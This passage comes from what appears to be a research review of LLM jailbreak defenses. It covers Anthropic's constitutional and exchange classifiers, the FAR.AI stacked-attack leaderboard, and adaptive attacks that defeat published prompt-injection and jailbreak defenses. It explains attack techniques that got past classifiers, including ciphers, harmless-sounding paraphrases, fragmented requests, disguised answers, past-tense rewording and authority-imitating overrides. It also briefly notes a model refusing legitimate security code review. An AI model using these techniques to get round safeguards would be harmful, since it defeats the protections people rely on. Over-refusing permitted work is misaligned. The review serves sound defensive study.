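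The two tests disagree partly because their methods differed. MLCommons used the attack settings that had worked best on three other models, while Struppek and colleagues looked for attacks that would work on this one. Two of their attacks needed access to parts of the input that ordinary chat users don't control, although the public jailbreak needed only the user's message. The requests also covered different subjects, and Struppek and colleagues don't say how many they used or who graded the answers.

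Averaging across attacks can also hide a serious weakness. If one attack out of eleven always worked and the other ten never did, the average success rate would be only 9%, lower than the 11.08% that the MLCommons models averaged with no attack. A model could therefore have a negative gap and still be defenseless against one attack that anyone can copy, which is the one real attackers will use.

All three attacks work through ordinary language or a false context, so the results are consistent with models being vulnerable to semantic attacks. Struppek and colleagues didn't test any encodings, so their results don't show whether models resist encodings better.

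### Combining techniques against four leading models

A larger FAR.AI test, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), did include encodings, along with many other techniques. The test used 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources: 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 additions such as personas and false authority, 17 ways of transforming text or turning it into images, and six follow-up messages. A program combined these into stacked attacks, each with at most one of the 17 transformations, which still allowed more than 100 million combinations.

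In July 2026, the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had built from the same building blocks. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
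|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The results for Grok and Gemini count against the hypothesis in one respect, because they show that attacks can be very easy to generate and still get through. A script can produce random combinations for almost nothing, and finding one that worked reliably cost only about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues point out that developers could use the same method to produce millions of training examples if necessary.

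When experts chose the combinations, the share that became universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini, compared with random selection. The experts relied on a few effective techniques, whereas the random combinations included many techniques that did nothing or made the attack worse. But the models and subject areas most vulnerable to random combinations were also most vulnerable to expert ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the experts did not find a different kind of weakness. For these two models, people's main advantage was choosing well from a list that a program could also search.

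Protection also varied by subject. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as its predecessor or more so. The newer model or its filters more likely became better at spotting dangerous biology, whatever form the request took, than at recognizing certain attack techniques. Training against those techniques should have reduced vulnerability in every area. Claim 2 compares only attack families, so it leaves out differences between subjects, which may matter just as much to a developer.

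The results for Claude and GPT also limit the claim, because they show that developers can protect a model against fixed attacks of both kinds, including stacked ones. Both models resisted encodings, role-play, false authority and combinations of them, at least to the extent that no combination became universal. An attack that works on half of the requests would not count as universal. In its summary of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either model with this method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

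Timm and colleagues used the same pool of techniques and the same number of combinations for all four models, so the models can be compared fairly. The totals alone don't show whether encodings or semantic techniques contributed more to the successful combinations. The researchers deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model. They fixed the follow-up messages in advance, so the test did not include conversations in which a person reads each reply and decides what to try next.

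## What got past Anthropic's classifiers trained on synthetic attacks?

Anthropic has let people attack its guard classifiers for thousands of hours, adapting their attempts to each reply. It has also described how it produced the classifiers' synthetic training data. Outsiders rarely see both the training method and the failures, so this case is useful for checking whether the attacks that get through are the ones that are hard to mass-produce. The successful attacks included paraphrases, ciphers and requests split into fragments. One important improvement needed no new training data.

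### How Anthropic produced the training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system for stopping Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first tried training a model on attacks that had worked, but in early experiments the protection didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They therefore trained two classifiers. One checks the user's input. The other checks the model's output as it is generated and can stop it partway, but doesn't have access to the input.

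They produced the training data in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is on the harmful list and explaining high-school chemistry is on the harmless one.
2. A model without safety training wrote requests covering every item on both lists, then wrote harmful and harmless answers. Another model discarded accidental refusals.
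3. An automated process multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, applying known jailbreak techniques, or stacking several of these changes. The changes were supposed to preserve meaning, so each new version kept its label.
4. For automated red teaming, a model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and wrote new ones. It could also write long conversations, by first outlining the stages and then filling them in.

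The attacks from the fourth step, together with the harmless examples that balanced them, usually made up less than 2% of the training data. Many of these attacks drew harmful text that did not answer the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers therefore kept an attack only if the answer it drew overlapped enough with an unrestricted model's answer to the plain question. An improved version of the system left this data out because the harmless examples were so similar to the harmful categories that they blurred the distinction.

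So the attacks that needed the most checking were scarce because they were hard to label. This fits claim 1 and the earlier account of costs. But Sharma and colleagues withhold some details for security and don't give counts by attack family, so it isn't clear whether encodings outnumbered paraphrases in the rest of the data.

The input classifier's instructions also required it to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, regardless of the message's content, and any conversation too garbled to understand. A classifier can apply this rule without decoding anything, and the rule affects few harmless users. If these classifiers resist ciphers well, this rule may be a bigger reason than the number of cipher examples.

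### Testing on unfamiliar techniques

Adding more kinds of transformation to the training data generally helped the classifiers catch more attacks at the same rate of false alarms, as did adding more data and using larger models. Including examples based on the harmless half of the constitution improved robustness by more than 40%. Harmless lookalikes had also mattered in *WildTeaming at Scale*.

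For the main automated test, the researchers used the improved version, which covers only chemical weapons. They built attacks on ten questions by combining published jailbreaks, techniques their own testers invented, and text changes such as ciphers and translation. They dropped any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from an unrestricted model. Of the remaining attempts, 5,681 used techniques absent from the training transformations, including some designed to get past classifiers.

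The guarded system refused over 95% of the held-out attempts, while Claude without classifiers refused 14%. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports the same result as a fall in the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But it gives the number of prompts as 10,000, so it is unclear whether the percentages cover only the 5,681 held-out attempts or a larger set.

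Either way, the result counts against the idea that synthetic training protects only against the techniques it includes. The test was still easier in some ways than it sounds. Every attack was designed to get answers to the same ten questions, and the researchers had used their jailbreak dataset to choose how suspicious a message must look before the classifiers block it. Only the prompts were held out, so a new attack could still produce the kind of answer the output classifier had seen in training. That classifier did better on the held-out set than on the rest. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the new attacks also tended to garble the model's answers, which made the answers look more suspicious.

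The improved system increased refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. But it wrongly flagged 26% of difficult graduate-level chemistry questions.

### What human attackers got through

The held-out attempts were a static test set. To test the defense against adaptive attacks, Anthropic had earlier invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. This was a stricter standard than the one in the FAR.AI test. About 183 people actively participated, and the researchers estimated that they spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of just over 3,000 to about 7,400.

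The participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained a universal jailbreak. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions in at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged its answer.

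These results came at a price that no commercial product could accept, since the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

Participants tried encodings, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, and splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts. But the best reports mainly used two other strategies. One was paraphrasing the question in harmless-sounding language, often by replacing a dangerous term with a vaguer one. The other was asking for very long answers.

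Sharma and colleagues think the paraphrases mostly exploited the grading, although they look like what the hypothesis predicts, semantic attacks getting past a defense trained on synthetic data. The automated grader had a list of key points for each question and gave credit for each one an answer covered, so a long answer about a related but harmless subject could score well. In one example, the answer covered 8 of 12 points, compared with 10 for an unrestricted model's answer to the real question, but the researchers judged it much less useful than it looked.

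Another result partly supports them. The researchers gave a random sample of the program's prompts to a model with no safety training, and only about 16% got an answer that met the half-detail standard. The model wasn't trained to refuse, so most of the other prompts had probably lost too much of the original question to get a useful answer. The same drift makes paraphrases hard to label. However, the sample covered all kinds of attempts, including early failures, so it doesn't show that the best paraphrases had drifted as far.

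One reason to take the paraphrases more seriously is that attackers who hide a substance's name still know what it is, and they may be able to apply a general answer to it. Whether that would work depends on how much the missing details matter, which a list of key points can't measure. The researchers read some of the answers and concluded that the answers left out what someone would need, but they were judging their own defense. Their conclusion seems right for the most generic answers but is less certain for the highest-scoring ones, so the paraphrases are only weak evidence that the classifiers were vulnerable to semantic attacks.

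According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in a public demonstration in February 2025 attacking a system meant to block questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's list of the most successful strategies begins with ciphers and encodings that got past the output classifier. The others include role-play, replacing harmful keywords with innocent ones, and inserting instructions meant to override the model's own.

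Ciphers were among the attacks that worked, even though encodings are the easiest attacks to generate, the training data included known jailbreak techniques, and Anthropic had written a rule specifically against ciphers. This is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the hypothesis, although the list of successful attacks isn't a ranking.

The difference between the two events may come from how strict the classifiers were. A filter that blocks nearly half of all traffic probably stops almost anything that looks odd, so attackers have to use requests that look ordinary. The demonstration probably used classifiers closer to the improved version, which refused far less and would have been more likely to let ciphers through. If so, the kind of attack that succeeds depends partly on where the developer sets the threshold, even when the training data stays the same.

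### Split requests and disguised answers

Anthropic kept testing classifiers of this design. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two kinds of attack could defeat them.

Two kinds of attack got past the classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a request into fragments and scatters them through harmless material. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for dangerous substances or by answering in metaphors. Someone who knows the code can understand the answer, but a classifier that checks only the output may not flag it. An attacker can use both methods together.

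Neither kind of attack is necessarily hard to generate synthetically. Splitting up a request can be mechanical, and so can replacing one word with another, although a good metaphor takes more work. Sharma and colleagues had already trained Anthropic's input classifier to block attempts to disguise an output so that it couldn't be read without the input. The attacks worked anyway, so a complete absence of training examples can't be the explanation.

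Splitting a request into fragments failed in Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's test, but it helped against Anthropic's system, where attackers also had to get past classifiers. The input classifier received harmless-looking fragments, and the output classifier received a disguised answer without the instructions that explained it.

These attacks also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other. They don't find this reassuring, because the large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

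### Judging the answer together with the question

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the user's input, then keeps checking the input and the model's answer together as the model writes. A disguised answer is easier to recognize next to the instructions for the disguise. The researchers also expected the change to help with split requests, because a model reassembling the fragments often produces text that looks like a cipher, which the classifier had learned to block.

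They then ran another reward program, with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The table shows the results for the old design, the exchange classifier and two later systems, with compute use given relative to the old design.

| System | High-risk findings | Queries by attackers | Findings per 100,000 queries | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
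|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the old design's rate of high-risk findings and refused less of the ordinary traffic. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

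Cunningham and colleagues achieved this without any training specific to the new task. They found that their standard input classifier already worked well as an exchange classifier, so they used it as one. No one had to generate, check or label examples of split requests or disguised answers. If a classifier gets better at stopping an attack when it is given more of the conversation, a shortage of training examples was not the only thing limiting it. Its limited view of the conversation is a rival explanation to claim 3, and would also explain why attacks that a script can mass-produce got through.

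However, the exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the old output classifier was a smaller, less capable model. That difference could account for some of the improvement. Testing the same larger model on the answers alone would separate the effect of model size from the effect of seeing the whole exchange.

The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the old design and Claude Opus 4 in the new one. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because the classifier mostly determines how well a guarded system resists attacks. The change of model could still have affected the result in either direction. Opus 4 may have had better safety training, but Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models are also better at following complicated disguises.

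The numbers are small, too. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four findings instead of two. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 findings about a quarter of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation once the later systems are included. Together, the three systems that judge whole exchanges had eight findings in 993,000 queries, and a difference that large in their favor would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. But the two later systems also used newer classifiers, and Anthropic had changed some of the questions and rewards.

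Cunningham and colleagues don't say which kinds of attack produced the findings, so their results support the general point that visibility matters but don't show how much the exchange classifier reduced split requests or disguised answers.

### A cheaper system and its limits

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier checks every conversation and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger one, which makes the final decision. Because the first stage only passes conversations on, its false alarms don't annoy users, so it can flag conversations on weaker evidence.

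The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal state. As the model processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers, a. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The system averages the scores over recent tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. The model already computes the numbers the probe uses, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a larger exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computation for Claude Opus 4.

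The probe provides further evidence that adding training data doesn't always improve a defense. It was trained on about a quarter of the available examples, and adding more did not help. It did almost as well as the larger classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Their scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers, even though both were trained on the same kind of examples, apparently because the probe detects signals in the model's internal state that the text alone doesn't show. The researchers chose the weights for the combination using the test data, which makes it look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well.

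In about 1,700 hours of attacks, people found one high-risk weakness in the final system. They found no universal jailbreak, though one may still exist. Expert testers outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage cascade, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack also produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit their defenses to a limited set of cases.

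Some requests remain hard to judge even when a classifier sees the whole conversation. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5. Security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, reviewed the report. She says the model refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. She considers this legitimate defensive work, not a bypass. As in the 2025 dispute over the paraphrases, people disagreed about whether the reworded request was still harmful.

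Anthropic had little trouble training against this wording once it knew about it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days after the US government restricted the model over the report, says that a new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. However, ordinary programmers' harmless requests now set off the classifier more often. In a later post, Anthropic explains that legitimate security testing differs from harmful testing in who is doing it and with what authorization. The conversation may not contain that information, in which case a classifier can't get it from more training examples or a better view of the text.

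## Does training on one kind of attack protect against others?

Training against one kind of attack often protects a model against others, at least on fixed lists of attacks, so claim 4 is too strong. In one experiment, a defense trained only on plain harmful requests blocked nearly the same number of attacks as one trained on a mixture. But this protection shrinks when attackers adapt to the defense, and the experiments with the clearest results leave out encodings.

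### The precedent in image recognition

In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misidentify an image. The main remedy was adversarial training. At each step, a program searches for the change that most confuses the network in its current state, and the network then learns to label the altered image correctly. The search stays within a fixed limit, such as

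change to any pixel ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. The network therefore practices against one precisely defined kind of attack.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested networks trained against one kind of change on other kinds, including small rotations. Training against one kind did not guarantee protection against the others and sometimes made a network more vulnerable to them. They proved that some trade-off of this sort must exist in a simple statistical model. Networks trained on several kinds of change at once also resisted each kind less well than networks trained on that kind alone.

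*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) moved further from pixel noise by adding artificial fog, snow and compression errors, each adjusted to fool the network. Training against one distortion, or even several, did not make networks robust to distortions absent from their training.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), networks trained on a fixed collection of altered images failed quickly once attackers adapted. Training gave meaningful protection only when the program kept searching for new attacks against the network as it learned, and then only against the kinds of alteration included in the search.

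Language models could generalize across attacks better than image models do across corruptions. Fog and pixel noise have little in common, but the same harmful request can be written in cipher or phrased persuasively. A model that understands both versions could in principle recognize the harm in each. Whether it does depends on what it learns to recognize in safety training.

### What safety training changes inside a model

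In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language in which they controlled every example. They generated strings of text from a grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols into other symbols with fixed probabilities. Each input combined one of these strings with two task symbols. Each task symbol stood for a fixed substitution of one symbol for another, and the model had to apply both substitutions to the string.

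Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination of task and text. The researchers compare this to English, where asking how to design a bomb is harmful, but asking how to design a bicycle or asking for the history of bombs is harmless. Safety training taught the model to output a special empty symbol for unsafe combinations and to carry out the task for safe ones.

The researchers then compared the model's weights, the numbers it learns, before and after safety training. In the part of the network they examined, the change is a table of numbers ΔW added to the original table W. If a is the list of numbers that represents an input at that point, then

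output after safety training = W·a + ΔW·a

For safe inputs, the second term was close to zero, so the model processed them much as before. For unsafe inputs, it was large and pointed in directions that the original weights hardly used. This moved unsafe inputs into a separate cluster, where the model refused them. When the researchers multiplied ΔW by a factor greater than 1 before adding it to the original weights, a model trained with the weakest of their three methods resisted jailbreaks better and still performed well on safe inputs.

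To imitate an encoding or a rare language, they used different symbols for familiar tasks. The model had learned these symbols before safety training, which never included them. When such an attack succeeded, ΔW·a was about as small as for a safe input. The model could still interpret the task, but the weights added by safety training had little effect, so it answered as it would have before that training. This shows, inside a network, the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described.

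The analysis covers only attacks that succeeded, so it can't show how often attacks in unfamiliar forms succeed. Attacks also didn't need an unfamiliar form to work. Against a model trained with one of the stronger methods, the most successful attack worked 97.2% of the time using only familiar task symbols, applied to text that blended safe and unsafe material. Another attack that mixed a safe task with an unsafe one worked 31.5% of the time. A model can therefore miss harm in a form it knows well, and attacks that exploit this are more like semantic attacks than encodings.

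The separate clusters also appeared in Llama 2 and Llama 3 when the researchers gave them 500 ordinary-language instructions. If real safety training works this way, protection should carry over between two attack families whenever the model represents them similarly at the point where the added weights act. For example, if the model has already decoded a cipher by that point, the request might trigger a refusal the model learned from plain English.

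### Requests in the past tense

A small change in wording can be enough to get past refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a model reword harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. With 20 rewordings of each request, the attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%, though some of that increase came from the extra attempts. Rewordings in the future tense worked less well, so refusals had generalized better to the future tense than to the past.

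The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and past-tense harmful requests paired with refusals. With enough refusal examples, the attack stopped working. Over-refusal rose as the share of refusals grew, which is unsurprising because many past-tense questions are harmless questions about history.

This supports claim 4, because refusals learned mostly from other wordings had not protected the models. But it fits less well with claim 3. A program can put a million requests into the past tense for very little money, and the results are still semantic attacks. Developers had left the gap open even though examples were cheap, most likely because nobody had thought to look for it.

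### Evidence that protection spreads

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against claim 4. Its defense adjusts some of a model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier parts of the text, while the model reads a prompt, without changing the model's weights. Training determines which 20% of the heads to adjust and how far to turn each one up or down. This takes as few as 30 examples, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. The harmful ones are paired with refusals in the model's own style.

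The researchers tested the defense on five open models with nine kinds of harmful prompt. Six kinds contain odd-looking strings that an optimization program found. The other three are plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and prompts from PAIR, the automated rewriting program. They then varied only the harmful prompts used to train the defense. The table shows the share of harmful prompts rejected, averaged over the five models. "Optimized strings" means GCG, the only optimization method used in training.

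| Harmful training examples | Human-written jailbreaks | Optimized strings | PAIR | All nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 57% | 70% | 49% | 71.2% |
| Plain requests only | 94% | 96% | 94% | 96.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98.3% |
| Optimized strings only | 94% | 98% | 92% | 97.2% |
| Equal mixture of the three | 89% | 98% | 92% | 96.6% |

Training on fifteen plain requests, none of them jailbreaks, protected models nearly as well overall as training on the mixture, and better against jailbreaks written by people. Over-refusal on harmless prompts that contain alarming words was 10.3% after this training, compared with an average of 8.6% without the defense, so the models had not simply become more likely to refuse everything.

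These results are hard to reconcile with claim 4, but they don't show that learning about one attack teaches a model about another. Training on optimized strings protected against human-written jailbreaks no better than training on plain requests did. The protection that carried over probably came from a stronger tendency to refuse harmful content, however the prompt presented it. Human-written jailbreaks were the best training examples, which suggests that semantic examples may be more useful than their number implies, although each training set contained only 15.

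The models had also been through their developers' own safety training, which may have included jailbreaks. An attack missing from the added defense's training may therefore have appeared in the model's earlier training. Without the added defense, the models rejected 71.2% of the prompts, so adjusting their attention heads may have strengthened refusals they had already learned.

The test has no separate category for encodings or for conversations that build up over several turns. Two-thirds of the overall score comes from optimized strings, which matter little to the hypothesis. The over-refusal test also leaves out harmless requests inside jailbreak-style prompts, the kind of control that Claude v1.3 failed.

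A study of a detector gives a second, weaker sign that training on one kind of attack protects against others. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) built HERALD, which measures how far a language model's internal state at each layer points in a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A small classifier then classifies the prompt by how these measurements change from layer to layer. They trained HERALD on the public dataset WildGuardMix and tested it on others, including WildJailbreak.

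Because those two datasets share a source of real conversations, the researchers also picked out 412 WildJailbreak prompts meant to be as different as possible from the training data. These prompts had few word pairs in common with it and used attack strategies that, according to the researchers, it did not contain. They scored each detector by F1, which falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms:

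F1 = 2 × attacks caught ÷ (2 × attacks caught + attacks missed + false alarms)

The scores below are out of 100. The first two detectors read the internal state of the same open model, OLMo 2.

| Detector | All of WildJailbreak | The 412 chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD | 98.4 | 95.7 |
| Simple classifier on the model's internal state | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2, Google's guard classifier | 96.9 | 94.2 |
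| Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard classifier | 96.4 | 94.8 |

The two guard classifiers had not trained on WildGuardMix, but their scores also fell, by 2.7 and 1.6 points. The chosen prompts must therefore be somewhat harder in general, so unfamiliarity can explain little of HERALD's 2.7-point drop.

It is less certain that the strategies were really new. The researchers list role-play and fictional framing among those absent from the training set, which is surprising because the data came from real conversations, where both are common. The drop was larger when they changed the whole training set. HERALD scored up to 12.7 points lower on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, when trained on the Aegis dataset than when trained on WildGuardMix. The two datasets differ in subject, style and attack family, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these differences. But it shows that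 a loss of a few points on one chosen subset may understate the loss on unfamiliar data.

### Why a fixed test can overstate protection

Every result in those two tables comes from a static test set. Even when a test includes a family of attacks that the defense wasn't trained on, those prompts may all have been written for a different, undefended model. Optimized strings are especially fragile because a program tunes them to one model's exact behavior. A defense that changes this behavior slightly may break the old strings without making it much harder to find new ones.

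This can be checked because Obidov and colleagues also ran PAIR directly against models defended with the plain-request version of AttentionSwitch, so the program could revise its prompts in response to the defended model. Across the five models, the attack success rate was 51% without the defense, 6% on the fixed PAIR prompts and 18% when PAIR adapted. The defense appears to have stopped 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the fixed test, but only 64% in the adaptive test.

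On Llama 3.1, almost none of the protection remained when PAIR could adapt to the defense. PAIR succeeded on 28.5% of requests without the defense, 1.7% in the fixed test and 21.7% when it could adapt. With 235 requests, the difference between 28.5% and 21.7% could be due to chance. Most of the protection remained on Vicuna, an older open model, where the adaptive attack succeeded on 7.7% of requests, compared with 52.8% without the defense. Training on plain requests therefore gave some models real protection against a semantic attack not used in training, but a fixed test would not have shown which models.

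Unlike a fixed list of prompts, an adaptive attacker learns from the replies and gets more tries. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) separated these two advantages in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They tested defenses that need no training, such as reminders added to the prompt and a final check of the answer, on two small open models. They first sent each of 300 harmful prompts once, then let another small model make up to ten attempts at each harmful goal.

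The attack success rate was 8 to 40 percentage points higher with ten attempts than with the fixed prompts. On Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, it rose from 34.0% to 74.3% without a defense and from 9.7% to 45.0% with the strongest defense. That defense reduced successful attacks by 71% on the fixed prompts but by only 39% against ten attempts.

Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra tries. In a sample of 100 harmful goals, an attacker that never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 70 without a defense and on 41 with the strongest defense. These defenses don't learn from examples, so the experiment can't show whether protection against one family of attacks extends to others.

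### Twelve defenses against stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues gave attackers far more resources. They tested 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material a model reads for its user, such as a web page or email. The results therefore apply to jailbreaks mainly by analogy, though the two problems have a lot in common.

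The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Each proposed a prompt, scored the result, kept what worked and tried again. The first used mathematical signals from inside the target model to choose better text. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, as in automated red teaming. The third kept a pool of promising prompts and had a model write new variants, using up to 800 queries per task. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed.

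| How the defense works | Defenses | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters inputs with a classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the rest |
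| Uses a hidden test to detect tampering | Data Sentinel, MELON | More than 80% for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

The second row matters most for claim 4. All three of those defenses train on program-generated examples, in the hope that the protection will extend to attacks the model hasn't seen. One of them, MetaSecAlign, is a trained version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Compared with the original model, training cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 35% to 5%, but cut that of the program that evolves its prompts only from 100% to 96%. The typical number of queries before that program's first success rose from 14 to 37.

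Some of the other defenses retained part of their effect. Without an added defense, the same program succeeded on 75% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini. With Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, the program succeeded on 47%. PIGuard reduced the program's success rate on all four models in that comparison, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

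The human contest covered only prompt injection. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 tasks that both people and the evolving program attempted, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. This compares many people with a single run of the program. Only three people tried all 29 tasks. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program, so much of the human advantage came from having many people try.

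These failures don't prove that protection doesn't spread between attack families, because an adaptive attacker may have found either a new family or a better version of one that the defense had trained on. Nasr and colleagues don't count successes by family, but they report that most successful attacks on the trained defenses imitated instructions from a higher authority, and that many prompts that got past the classifiers did not look harmful. This fits the idea that semantic attacks are hard to cover. But without equally determined attacks from the families in the training data, nobody can tell whether the defenses were weaker against unfamiliar ones.

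The researchers also deliberately gave attackers generous computing resources, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how many resources that would take. A defense that fails their test may still stop casual attackers. Anthropic's classifiers refused more than 95% of held-out attempts, and a few determined people later got past them, which shows that similar systems can block most attempts and still be broken.

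### The experiment still needed

A direct test of claim 4 would train several copies of the same model and hold out one attack family from each. The results would be easiest to interpret if the experiment worked as follows:

1. Each family contributes the same number of usable examples, built from the same harmful requests. When a family is left out, plain harmful requests take its place, so that every copy trains on the same total.
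2. One further copy trains on all the families, and another on plain harmful requests alone. With six families, this makes eight copies of the model.
3. An adaptive attacker then tries each family against each copy, using new harmful requests. It gets the same number of tries and the same computing budget for every family.
4. The researchers adjust every copy to the same over-refusal rate, such as 5%, before comparing them.

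The copy trained on plain requests is essential. As the AttentionSwitch results show, a model can become much harder to jailbreak without learning anything about jailbreaks. For each held-out family, the amount of protection that comes from the other families is

carry-over = (A − B) ÷ (A − C)

where A is the attack success rate after training on plain requests alone, B is the rate with the family left out, and C is the rate with every family included. If A is 60%, B is 20% and C is 10%, carry-over is 0.8, so the other families supply four-fifths of the protection that the full training set adds. A value near zero would support claim 4, and a negative one would mean that training on the other families had made the model more vulnerable, as sometimes happened in image recognition. If A and C are nearly equal, the measure tells us nothing, because there is no added protection to explain.

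Researchers should limit over-refusal separately for each family of attacks, measuring it on harmless requests disguised in the same way. Otherwise, a model could refuse every ciphered message, keep its overall over-refusal rate at 5%, and appear to have learned to recognize harm in ciphers. The researchers would also need to confirm that the model can read each encoding.

The choice of held-out families could determine the result. If role-play is held out but fictional framing stays in, the model may learn nearly everything it needs to resist role-play from fictional framing, because the two are so similar. A stricter version would hold out all semantic attacks and train only on encodings, then do the reverse. This version comes closest to the situation the hypothesis describes, where a developer has plenty of examples of ciphers and typos but very few of persuasion.

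Repeating the experiment with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples per family would also help with claim 3. It would measure each family's k, from the earlier budget model, which would help separate variety from price as an explanation.

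## How can developers defend against attacks they cannot mass-produce?

Developers can partly make up for missing attack examples by giving the model written principles, having it reason more before each answer, adding a few fresh cases, hiring experts, or checking the whole conversation. Each method stops some attacks that training missed, but most can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Attacks that build up over a conversation or split a request into parts are still the hardest to stop.

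### Training on principles instead of attacks

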